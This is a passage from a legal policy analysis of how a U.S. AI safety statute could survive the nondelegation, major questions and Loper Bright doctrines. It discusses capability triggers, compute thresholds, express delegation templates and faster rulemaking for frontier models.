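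*Field* concerned foreign trade, so a judge who shared Thomas's views could say it has no bearing on domestic rules. The Brooklyn Bridge case is a better example. Congress provided that the bridge would be lawful if the Secretary of War found that it would not interfere with shipping on the East River. The Court held in 1883 that Congress had not given up any authority, because Congress had made the rule and the Secretary had only established a fact.

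An AI statute could ban the release of any covered model that completes a listed task, such as breaking into a replica of a power company's network without human help, and tell the Secretary to determine which models have done so. It could instead ban the release of every covered model until the Secretary finds that the model has passed its tests. Gorsuch suggested a similar structure in *Gundy*, saying Congress could have required every earlier offender to register and let the Attorney General exempt those who posed no imminent hazard. Requiring approval before release would reduce the delegation risk but make a First Amendment challenge more likely.

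A trigger that looks factual can still require a policy judgment. Even in 1892, whether a foreign duty was "unreasonable" was hardly a plain question of fact. For AI, the greater difficulty is measurement. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that no agreed methods exist for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. The framework it examines leaves the AI testing center to develop those methods later, with the companies whose models the center would evaluate.

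If Congress chose "loss of control" as a trigger today, the agency would first have to invent a way to measure it, and its choice of measure could decide which models the law blocks. A list of concrete tasks avoids this problem but will become outdated sooner. The list would also have to be fairly long, since a developer could train a model to do badly on a short one.

### A cap on how fast capabilities may grow

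The power to limit how quickly AI models improve would be the hardest to delegate. Such a limit would affect every frontier developer and many of the businesses that use their models, while a decision about one model's release affects one company. By the reasoning in *Whitman*, broader powers require more guidance from Congress, so this one would require a good deal. But guidance would also be hardest to write here, because there is no agreed unit for measuring capability.

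| Hypothetical wording | Current test | Gorsuch's test |
|---|---|---|
| The Secretary may limit capability growth to a safe pace. | Doubtful, unless the rest of the Act gives "safe" a definite meaning | Fails, because the Secretary decides how much risk is acceptable |
| The Secretary shall set the pace requisite to complete the Act's safety tests before each major advance. | Probably passes, by analogy with *Whitman* | Doubtful, because the Secretary decides what counts as a major advance |
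| Capabilities may double no more than once a year on a measure that the Secretary selects. | Probably passes if the Act says what makes a good measure | Doubtful, because the choice of measure decides how strict the cap is |
| No developer may use more than four times the computing power of its largest model that has passed the Act's tests. | Passes | Probably passes, because the Secretary only finds whether a model has passed |

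The yearly doubling rule settles very little, even though it contains a number, because its effect depends on which measure the Secretary picks. Suppose scores on one measure have been doubling every four months and scores on another every twelve. Applying the cap to the first would cut growth from eightfold a year to twofold, while applying it to the second would change nothing. The majority in *Consumers' Research* made the same point about the $5 trillion cap, which was definite but not a real limit.

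The computing rule is the easiest to defend. If a developer's largest approved model took 10^26 operations to train, its next could take up to 4 × 10^26, and the one after that 1.6 × 10^27. The pace would depend on how quickly each model passed its tests rather than on fixed dates. Congress would also need to set a starting figure for companies with no approved model. But this is one of the weaker rules for safety, because a better training method can produce a much more capable model from the same number of operations.

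Congress could avoid this problem by making the final decision itself. Gorsuch wrote in *Gundy* that Congress may ask agencies or other experts to study a problem and recommend legislative language. The statute could impose the computing rule at once and require the Secretary to propose a better measure every year, with a guaranteed vote in each chamber. The new measure would have to pass both chambers and go to the President, since the Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber cannot exercise legislative power alone. If Congress failed to act, the computing rule would stay in force.

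This would be slower than letting the Secretary set the pace, perhaps by a year or more. But a cap on AI progress would be one of the most consequential economic rules in American history, so it is reasonable to expect Congress to vote on how strict the cap should be.

### When breaking the regulator's rules is a crime

Safety advocates may want prison terms for executives who release a dangerous model, especially if fines are small compared with the profits. Congress can attach criminal penalties to agency rules. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), the forest case that Gorsuch cited, the Court allowed prosecutions for grazing sheep without the permit that the Agriculture Department's rules required. Congress itself had made it a crime to break those rules and had set the penalty.

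The Court has not settled whether Congress must give more guidance when a violation is a crime. It left the question open in *Touby* because the drug law would have satisfied even a stricter test, and the justices who upheld the registration law in *Gundy* applied the ordinary one. But Gorsuch was especially troubled that the Attorney General, the country's chief prosecutor, could help write the criminal law he enforced. He also closely linked this concern to the rule against vague laws, since a statute without definite standards gives neither the agency nor the public enough guidance.

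The statute itself should therefore define the crimes, and they should be few. Good candidates are lying to the regulator about test results and knowingly releasing a model against an order. Congress could punish breaches of the technical rules with civil fines. That would meet most of Gorsuch's concern about prosecutors, but it wouldn't satisfy Thomas, who counts a fine as a loss of property.

### Strict limits or flexibility

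Supporters of a stricter doctrine argue that the slow process of passing a law ensures broad support, whereas an agency can act on the views of one administration and reverse itself under the next. In *Gundy*, Gorsuch accused Congress of claiming credit for dealing with sex offenders while leaving the hard decision, and the blame, to the Attorney General. Members of Congress could easily do the same with AI by voting for "safety" and letting the Secretary decide whether to shut down a popular product.

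Defenders of flexibility reply that Congress cannot do its job without delegating, and that it has delegated from the start. In 1790 it let three officials grant patents for inventions they considered "sufficiently useful and important," with little further guidance. Defenders also doubt that judges can draw a clear line. Justice Scalia, who opposed vague laws, thought that once everyone accepts some discretion, the dispute is only about how much. Kavanaugh wrote in *Consumers' Research* that a definitive guide to applying the test is probably impossible.

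The argument for flexibility is unusually strong for AI because nobody can list every future danger in advance. But broad power is not always good for safety. A Secretary who is allowed to block models "in the public interest" could also decide never to block any, and critics would have no clear standard to cite against that decision. The named-harms clause, by contrast, uses "shall," so a Secretary who ignored a failed test would be breaking the law.

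Congress could list specific dangers in the statute and give the Secretary a limited power to add others. The Secretary might add a danger for one year if tests showed that it could kill as many people as those already listed, and only Congress could make the addition permanent. *Consumers' Research* offers some support, since the Court allowed the FCC to add principles consistent with those in the statute. But the Court expressly left open whether the FCC may also fund "advanced" and "additional" services, and Gorsuch said the FCC had funded them without applying the usual criteria. Congress should therefore give the power to add dangers its own criteria and put it in a separate section, so that a court that struck it down could leave the rest of the law in place.

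## Major questions and the need for clear authorization

Even if Congress gives an AI regulator enough guidance to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, a developer can still argue that a particular rule goes beyond the statute. The major questions doctrine makes that argument much easier to win when the stakes are high, because the regulator then needs clear authorization from Congress, and a plausible reading of a vague phrase is not enough.

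The nondelegation doctrine limits which powers Congress may give to agencies, while the major questions doctrine helps courts decide whether Congress actually gave an agency the power it claims. Adler's *The Delegation Doctrine* illustrates the difference with a case from the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress had temporarily banned some evictions, and few people doubted that it could let the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) do the same. When Congress declined to extend the ban, the CDC imposed its own under a law about stopping the spread of disease. The Supreme Court ruled against the CDC in 2021 because that law did not clearly cover housing.

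If a court finds that Congress delegated too much, the provision is void and every rule that depends on it is at risk. But if the court finds only that an agency lacked clear authorization, just the agency's action fails, and Congress can supply the missing authority in a new law.

### The test from West Virginia v. EPA

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base limits on power plant emissions on the "best system of emission reduction." For decades the EPA had interpreted this to mean cleaner equipment or fuel at each plant. In 2015 it set limits so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them that way. Owners would have had to burn less coal or pay for cleaner electricity elsewhere. The EPA projected that coal's share of the country's electricity would fall from 38 percent in 2014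 to 27 percent in 2030.

The Court accepted that a shift from coal to wind and gas could be a "system" in the dictionary sense. But it held that in extraordinary cases an agency must point to "clear congressional authorization." Several facts made this case extraordinary. The EPA had found a new power in an old and little-used section of the Act. Its plan would have cost billions of dollars and changed a whole industry, and it depended on judgments about the electric grid outside the agency's usual expertise. Congress had also repeatedly rejected similar programs.

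The Court did not say how many of these facts a case must have, or how large the stakes must be. A Cato Institute article, *West Virginia v. EPA: Some Answers About Major Questions*, objected that the opinion gave lower courts little guidance because it focused on whether the question was major and neglected the statute's text.

An approval requirement for frontier models would almost certainly count as a major question. Mark and Scher have no doubt that it would, noting that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 and that no agency has specific authority over what AI models can do. If an agency imposed the requirement under an old law, most of the other facts from *West Virginia* would also be present. The power would be new, and Congress has considered frontier AI bills without passing one.

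A narrower rule might not trigger the major questions doctrine. If an agency required five companies to fill in a form after a serious incident, the rule would cost little and leave their businesses unchanged, so a judge would probably interpret the statute in the ordinary way.

### How the justices divided over tariffs

The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in *Learning Resources*, the tariff case. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during a national emergency that arises largely from abroad. In 2025, President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs, which at one point reached 145 percent on most Chinese goods. On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

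All six justices in the majority relied on IEEPA's text. They reasoned that tariffs are taxes, that the statute's long list of powers mentions neither taxes nor tariffs, and that the government could not name any other statute in which the power to "regulate" includes the power to tax. Only three of them also relied on the major questions doctrine, so that part of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion is not a majority ruling.

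| Justices | Were the tariffs lawful? | Position on the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett | No | The doctrine applies, and the President lacked clear authorization. |
| Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson | No | The Court did not need the doctrine, because ordinary interpretation gives the same answer. |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito | Yes | The doctrine is sound, but IEEPA is clear enough, and the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs laws like this one. |

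Despite the split, *West Virginia* is still binding, and a majority of six justices accepts some version of the doctrine for domestic rules. If an agency used an old law to license American AI developers, all six would probably demand clear authorization.

The government argued that emergency laws should be exempt because they exist to let a President respond to unforeseen events. Roberts, writing for three justices, rejected this argument. He quoted a 1952 opinion warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies," and noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. By this reasoning, a President who responded to an AI disaster would still need clear authority.

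How the major questions doctrine applies to foreign affairs is less settled. Roberts refused to exempt tariffs from the doctrine because the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, but he did not decide how it applies to other powers that affect foreign relations. Dreeben (2026), in *Constitutional Duels in the Court's Rejection of Trump's Tariffs*, thinks the justices who support the doctrine could therefore agree in a later case about foreign affairs or national security.

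The government has a reasonable chance of defending a broad reading of an export law to control sales of AI chips to China. Three justices already favor an exemption from the major questions doctrine, and Kagan's group might uphold the controls without using the doctrine. The government's case would be much weaker if it relied on the same law to license models for American customers.

### Does the doctrine protect Congress or obstruct it?

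Defenders of the major questions doctrine point to the retrieval problem, which is that Congress has trouble taking back a power it has delegated because the President can veto the attempt. Capozzi (2025) notes in *In Defense of the Major Questions Doctrine* that the President's party almost always holds more than a third of the seats in at least one chamber, which is enough to block an override. Requiring clear authorization forces the President to bargain with Congress before acting.

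Critics think the doctrine frustrates the intent of the Congress that passed the law. Kagan has argued that legislators often choose broad words deliberately, because they know they cannot foresee every problem, and that judges should give those words their full meaning. Other critics say judges have no principled way to tell a major question from an ordinary one, so the doctrine increases the power of the courts. Adler, who is more sympathetic to the Court's results, would drop the separate category of major questions and ask for stronger evidence of a delegation as the claimed power grows.

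The doctrine's supporters also disagree about where it comes from. Barrett's example is a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them on an overnight trip to an amusement park. The trip was fun, but most people would say the babysitter went too far. Barrett treats this as common sense about what people mean. Gorsuch replies that the same trip might have been fine if the other parent had taken the children. In his view, the trip was wrong because the babysitter was using someone else's authority.

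Gorsuch traces this suspicion of delegated power back centuries. In 1786 an English court ruled that a company of knife makers could not seize a member's badly made forks, because Parliament had not expressly given the company the power to take property.

The disagreement between Barrett and Gorsuch could decide a close case about AI. Barrett says she would not abandon the most natural reading of a statute, so she might accept a broad power that is clear from context. Gorsuch wants clear words even if the natural reading favors the agency.

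Ronald Levin, a law professor and critic of the major questions doctrine, argues in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, published in The Regulatory Review, that the doctrine now looks weaker. He sees no sign that Roberts would have decided the tariff case differently without it, and he considers Barrett's support nominal at best. He may be right about Barrett, but the other five supporters would still be a majority in a domestic case, so a drafter should assume that the strong version of the doctrine applies.

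The major questions doctrine is biased against AI safety regulation, because an agency needs clear authorization to restrict a dangerous model but not to leave it alone. Still, Capozzi's concern is serious in this field, because a President who could license models under a vague old law could also deny licenses to companies he disliked.

### AI rules under existing statutes

The federal government has already tried to regulate frontier models under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for keeping the military supplied. In Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, President Biden used the Act to direct the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to describe their training plans, security and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025,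 before anyone had challenged it in court.

The legal argument for the reporting rule was fairly good. The Act lets the government collect information about industry, and the order called for reports from a few companies without requiring them to get permission for anything. A court might well have decided that the rule did not raise a major question.

An approval requirement under the same Act would probably fail. Mark and Scher explain that the Act lets the President put defense orders ahead of private contracts and stop people from hoarding scarce materials. Advanced chips might count as scarce, but model weights probably would not, because anyone who has them can copy them without limit. The Act's purpose is to increase the supply of useful goods, and a rule against releasing a model would restrict that supply.

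The Commerce Department could not simply make its AI testing center's evaluations compulsory either. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Mark and Scher note that the institute's statute covers voluntary standards and provides no penalties for ignoring them. The 30-day review in the June 2026 executive order avoids this problem because companies may refuse it.

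A President could probably use IEEPA to forbid Americans to do business with a foreign AI lab, since Presidents have long used it for sanctions of that kind. He would have much more trouble using it to stop a training run at an American company, because the threat must come largely from outside the United States and a foreign country or citizen must have an interest in the property involved. The President could argue that one foreign shareholder gives him control over everything the company owns, but a judge would be right to doubt that Congress meant to grant so much power that way.

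Consumer protection law covers some AI harms well. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. If a developer advertised safety tests it never ran, the FTC could sue it for deception without any new interpretation of the law.

It would be far more ambitious for the FTC to declare it "unfair" to release any model without its approval. Congress has defined an unfair practice as one that causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. That definition fits a customer who loses money because of a faulty product, but less well a case where criminals use a model to attack a hospital that was never the developer's customer.

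The FTC's recent defeat over noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival company, also suggests caution. In 2024 the agency tried to ban most of these agreements, which it said covered about 30 million people. It relied on "unfair methods of competition," a neighboring phrase in the same law. A federal judge in Florida ruled that the ban raised a major question and that the FTC probably lacked clear authority for it.

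### What a new statute fixes, and what it leaves open

A new AI statute would remove most of this risk, because the agency would no longer be finding an unexpected power in an old law. In a 2019 passage that Capozzi quotes, Kavanaugh wrote that Congress can authorize a major rule by deciding the major question itself and leaving the agency to carry out the decision, or by expressly giving the agency the power to decide.

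For example, Congress could write that "no developer may release a covered model without the Secretary's approval." It could instead write that "the Secretary may decide whether developers need approval before release." Both sentences clearly authorize an approval requirement. The first is safer, because under Gorsuch's nondelegation test, Congress probably could not leave such an important choice to the Secretary.

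The doctrine becomes a problem again when the agency faces a risk that Congress did not foresee. Suppose Congress passes a law in 2027 that requires testing AI models for hacking and weapons skills, and adds that the Secretary may take "other measures necessary to protect the public." Five years later, the main danger comes from large groups of AI agents that are harmless individually but cause serious damage together. The Secretary relies on the "other measures" phrase to limit how many agents a company may run at once, which costs the industry $50 billion a year. A court would probably call this a major question and find the phrase too vague to authorize the limit.

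The CDC's statute contained a very similar phrase, authorizing inspection, fumigation, pest extermination and "other measures." The Court interpreted the agency's general power in light of those modest examples. A court could read an AI statute just as narrowly if it lists only testing and paperwork before a general phrase.

Congress should therefore name the strongest measures it wants to allow, and describe the dangers by severity instead of technical cause. It could write that the Secretary may "suspend the use of a covered model, or limit the number of copies running at once, if the evidence shows that it is likely to kill 1,000 people by any means." That sentence would cover the groups of agents even if no legislator had thought of them. It would also keep the Secretary from using the power against smaller harms.

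Under *Learning Resources*, a statute that let the Secretary "regulate" large training runs, in the ordinary sense of that word, would probably not let him tax them. Six justices joined that part of the Court's reasoning. If Congress wants a charge on training, it must authorize it explicitly.

Explicit limits in other provisions can also lead a court to read a vague one narrowly. Roberts pointed out that when Congress lets a President set tariffs, it usually caps the rate or the duration, which made it harder to believe that IEEPA gave him unlimited tariff power. If one section of an AI statute allowed the Secretary to block a release for 180 days, a judge would be reluctant to find authority for an indefinite ban in a vague phrase elsewhere.

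An agency should also avoid leaving an important power unused for too long. One reason Roberts gave against the tariffs was that no earlier President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in half a century. An early regulation explaining when the Secretary would suspend a model would help show that the power was no surprise.

### The end of deference to agencies

Most disputes about an AI statute would be too small to raise a major question. Until 2024, agencies had an advantage in these cases because *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) required judges to accept any permissible interpretation of an ambiguous statute by the agency in charge of it, even if they would have read the statute differently.

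In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. The case concerned a federal agency's rule requiring fishing boats to pay for the government observers they carried. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They may give weight to the agency's view, especially when it depends on technical facts and has stayed the same over time, but it does not bind them.

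Suppose an AI statute requires tests for "serious cyber capabilities." The agency thinks this includes finding unknown flaws in software, while a developer thinks it covers only carrying out an attack. Under *Chevron*, the agency would probably have won because its reading is reasonable, but now the judge must decide which reading is better.

In her dissent, Justice Kagan asked what rules would constrain the development of AI and warned that courts would play a leading part in every field of federal regulation. She thought that agencies, not judges, have the relevant expertise.

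A good way for Congress to respond to *Loper Bright* is to write statutes that give agencies discretion. If that is the best reading of a statute, the court must respect Congress's choice. The judge then decides only the limits of that discretion and whether the agency gave sound reasons for what it did within them. If the statute required tests for "the cyber capabilities that the Secretary specifies by rule," the Secretary could include the ability to find software flaws, and a judge could not substitute a narrower list. Courts also still defer to agencies on questions of fact, such as whether a particular model passed its test.

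Developers may also benefit from this wording. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2024) quotes Andy Mergen's concern that the Court's recent decisions create instability for industries that depend on clear signals from regulators. A company that has spent months preparing for a set of tests would not want a judge to redefine them.

### A template for express delegation

In August 2026, *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argued that Congress was missing the opportunity to do so. Two years after *Loper Bright*, no chamber, committee or drafting office had changed how it writes delegations. The foundation proposed a standard form that names the agency, states the subject and minimum contents of the regulations, sets an 18-month deadline for the final rules, and limits the authority to 10 years. The committee would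 also publish an inventory of every regulation it believes the bill authorizes.

Similar practices already exist elsewhere. Montana requires each delegation to include guidelines on what the rules may and may not contain. European Union laws that delegate this kind of power must define the delegation's objectives, content, scope and duration, and a public register tracks the resulting rules.

An AI bill written in the usual way might contain this clause:

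> The Secretary may issue such rules as may be necessary to ensure that developers adequately test covered models.

With the foundation's template, it could become:

> (a) The Secretary shall issue regulations establishing the safety tests that a developer must run on a covered model before using or releasing it. The regulations shall specify, at a minimum:
>
> (1) tests of the model's ability to attack computer networks and to help people make biological or chemical weapons;
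>
> (2) how often the developer must repeat each test; and
>
> (3) the results that require the developer to withhold the model.
>
> (b) The Secretary shall issue the final regulations within 12 months of this Act's enactment.
>
> (c) The authority to issue regulations under this section ends after 10 years unless Congress renews it.

Paragraph (3) matters most under the major questions doctrine. The original clause mentions only testing, so a developer could argue that the Secretary may demand a test but may not block a model that fails it. The new clause expressly covers the decision to block a model. It also replaces "may" with "shall," which makes the regulations mandatory.

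The words "at a minimum" let the Secretary require other safety tests, but not other kinds of rules. A limit on the number of AI agents a company may run is not a safety test, so it would need separate authority. The foundation acknowledges that the template's clarity depends on what Congress puts in the list.

The template needs two changes for AI. Eighteen months is a long time in this field, so the example allows 12, though Congress might also have to simplify the rulemaking procedure to make that realistic. The template also has no provision for existing regulations if the agency's authority ends without renewal, so Congress should add that they stay in force.

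For this clause, the committee's inventory would list the tests, the schedule for repeating them, the results that block a model, the 12-month deadline and the 10-year limit. A committee could keep such an inventory without a new law or a vote of the whole chamber. The inventory would help the agency's lawyers stay within the statute and help later committees see when to renew it.

An inventory in a committee report would carry less weight in court than the statute, because Congress does not vote on the report. Justice Jackson wrote in *Learning Resources* that she would consult such reports, while Justice Gorsuch warned against relying on them. An inventory could also hurt the agency if a developer argued that Congress never meant to authorize a regulation missing from the list. The committee should state that the inventory is not exhaustive, and the statute itself should include every power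 the committee considers essential.

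## Defining the covered models so that the definition can change

Express delegation matters most in the definition of a covered model, because every duty in the statute depends on that definition. AI progress will also make the definition outdated sooner than any other part of the statute. An agency will then have to revise it, and developers can challenge each revision.

### What can trigger the duties

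Lawmakers have tried several criteria for deciding when rules on advanced AI apply. The Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, compares most of them in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

| Trigger | Is it clear who is covered? | When can anyone measure it? | How well does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, once the law states which operations count | Before training, by estimate | Poorly, because better methods need fewer operations |
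| Capability | Only if the law names the tests and scores | After training | Well, though individual tests wear out |
| Risk | No, because danger depends on how people use the model | With difficulty, even after release | Very well, because the harms stay the same |
| Novelty | Only if an agency lists the models it understands | After comparison with known models | Very well, because the line moves with the technology |
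| Company revenue | Yes | At any time, from the accounts | Fairly well, with adjustment for inflation |

A rule that applies before training more or less requires a compute threshold, since nobody can test an untrained model. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for danger. The institute warns that definitions built on layers of proxies tend to drift from their purpose. A threshold would also give developers a reason to train models just below it.

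Two versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, show how the way a drafter combines triggers changes which models a law covers. The version that the state senate passed covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, *or* any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation, so it would have covered new models that reached the same performance more efficiently. The final version covered only models that exceeded 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared small companies as computing became cheaper.

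Risk is a better criterion for blocking a model than for deciding whether the law covers it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If the same threshold decided coverage, a developer would need to know how dangerous its model was before knowing whether the law required testing it.

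Defining covered models by their novelty has a precedent in chemical regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies have made in the United States, and a company that wants to make a chemical not on the list must go through a review first. An AI regulator could keep a similar list of models that it understands well. But developers release updated versions every few weeks, and someone would have to decide which of them counted as new.

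The FRONTIER Act would set requirements in tiers by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Spending on computing would be a better measure of size than revenue. Revenue shows which developers can afford the duties, but a well-funded laboratory with no product could train the most capable model in the country and have no revenue.

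### How quickly 10^26 operations goes out of date

When President Biden's 2023 order and SB 1047 adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations, the most capable models had used about half that number or less. The threshold was meant to cover the next generation of models, whose abilities nobody could predict.

Developers have since learned to do more with less. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They assumed that a model's score, C, rises with the logarithm of its training operations, F:

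C = k log F + b

k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. They estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. For a fixed level of capability, the natural logarithm of F therefore falls by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year. Since e^1.77 is about 5.9, a developer needs roughly one-sixth as many operations as the year before to reach the same capability.

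The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k comes from only three families of models. The full range is from no gain to a fiftyfold gain each year. The table shows how many operations would produce a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations at the start.

| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
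| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

At the central estimate, a developer could match the original model with a tenth of the compute after about 15 months. Progress may have sped up since then. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Measures of what the finished models can do have not accelerated as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), so multiplying the efficiency estimate by seven would be a mistake.

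In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A statute with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would already have missed most of Anthropic's new models that year, though it might still have covered the strongest ones.

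Other developers appear to use far more compute. In early December 2026, Our World in Data's highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the notable models in the underlying database have no compute figure, so a regulator could not enforce a compute threshold from public information. The statute would have to make developers report their totals.

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

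David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He had warned in October that Anthropic's bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

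Sacks is right that a low fixed number would cover more and more ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper. But raising the number would leave out more of the dangerous models, because training methods are also improving. No fixed number solves both problems, so a workable definition needs a number that can change and a separate exemption for small developers.

### A statutory definition backed by an agency definition

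Congress can put a basic definition in the statute and let an agency fill in and update the details. Developers have fewer legal arguments against a definition that Congress wrote, while an agency can revise its own definition without a new act of Congress. The agency's definition may clarify the statutory one but generally cannot override it.

Biden's order used a similar structure. It described the models it targeted in general terms, such as models that could help non-experts make biological weapons, and told the Commerce Department to define and regularly update the technical conditions for reporting. Until the department did so, a placeholder threshold applied of 10^26 operations used in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. With a placeholder, the duties can apply at once even if the agency is slow to set its own conditions.

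The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bipartisan bill, took the opposite approach. It fixed the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the Secretary of Commerce could only recommend changes to Congress, at least once every two years. This would have removed almost any delegation problem. But if a recommendation came after two years, a developer would by then need only one thirty-sixth of the original compute at a sixfold yearly gain, and Congress would still have to act on the recommendation.

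The Senate bill also covered only models "accessible to users in the United States." A developer could argue that this leaves out a model that only its own staff use.

If Congress wants an agency to define a term, it should say so directly. The Institute for Law and AI illustrates the risk of leaving this unclear with a dispute over electric motors. A federal energy law told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors," but the law's definition of that term left some cases unclear. In 2010 the department issued a rule that covered motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was too powerful to be "small."

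A federal court upheld the rule in 2011 because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, which was enough under *Chevron*. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would more likely choose the better of the two readings. The department could still argue that its power to set standards implied a power to define the motors, but the law did not expressly grant that power. The institute thinks this argument would be less likely to succeed than the one that won in 2011.

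The same dispute could easily arise over AI. Suppose a statute required tests for "frontier models" and the Commerce Department decided that the term included any model trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. A developer whose model was just above that line would argue that it was far from the frontier, and a judge would decide the question without having to defer to the department. If the statute added the words "as the Secretary defines by rule," the department would be in a much stronger position.

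Even an express power to change the definition can be too narrow. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, defined by how many millions of operations they could theoretically perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself stopped being useful, and the controls did little for several years.

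An AI regulator that could update only "the number of operations" would have the same problem if compute stopped being a good measure of danger. Even a broader phrase, such as "the technical conditions," might not be enough. The institute imagines an agency that licenses models under that phrase, uses a compute threshold for ten years, and then switches to a capability test to cover a new kind of efficient model. A skeptical court could call this a major question and rule that Congress had never clearly approved the wider licensing scheme. Congress should therefore name capability as an alternative measure from the start.

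### How long an agency takes to change a definition

To change a threshold, an agency must normally go through the same public comment process as for a new rule. This process, called notice and comment, can take several months to several years. For significant rules, review by the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs typically adds several months.

A hypothetical timetable shows how much Congress could save by writing a faster procedure into the statute.

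| Step | Ordinary procedure | Faster procedure |
|---|---|---|
| White House review of the proposal | 90 days | None |
| Public comment | 60 days | 20 days |
| Answering comments and revising the rule | 120 days | 45 days |
| White House review of the final rule | 90 days | 15 days |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 60 days | None |
| Total | 420 days | 80 days |

If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, it would fall about eightfold in 420 days but only by about a third in 80 days. A new threshold set under the ordinary procedure could therefore be badly out of date on the day it took effect.

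An agency can sometimes move faster without help from Congress. The "good cause" exception lets it skip both the comment stage and the waiting period before a rule takes effect. The Commerce Department waived the 30-day wait in October 2023 for a rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China. But that waiver is weak precedent for a domestic AI rule, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the ordinary procedure.

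Courts usually want a specific reason for the hurry. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted an emergency vaccination rule for health care workers, partly because the government had found that acting before the winter flu season would reduce infections. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. NHTSA* (2018), a federal appeals court held that an agency could not create good cause through its own delay. An AI regulator might therefore succeed if it had just learned that a dangerous model would be released within weeks, but probably not if it had known for two years that its threshold was going out of date.

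It is safer for Congress to shorten the procedure itself. It can set a brief comment period, limit or waive White House review, and let rules take effect on publication. The statute must make these changes expressly, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not allow later laws to change its requirements by implication. A deadline alone may not be enough, since courts have often held that a tight deadline does not excuse an agency from taking comments.

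Congress should shorten the comment period rather than abolish it. Developers know how they count training operations and may spot a loophole that the agency has missed. Answering their objections also creates a record that helps the agency show a court that the new threshold isn't arbitrary.

### When a definition is too vague

The Due Process Clause requires a law to give fair notice of what it demands. A court may refuse to enforce a law that ordinary people cannot understand, or one so open-ended that officials can apply it however they like.

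Courts usually tolerate more vagueness in business regulations than in criminal laws. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected a facial challenge to a town's license requirement for shops selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs." It reasoned that businesses can study the rules in advance and ask officials what they mean, and that civil penalties do less harm than prison. The Court also said that a stricter test applies to laws that threaten free speech, which could matter for rules on releasing models.

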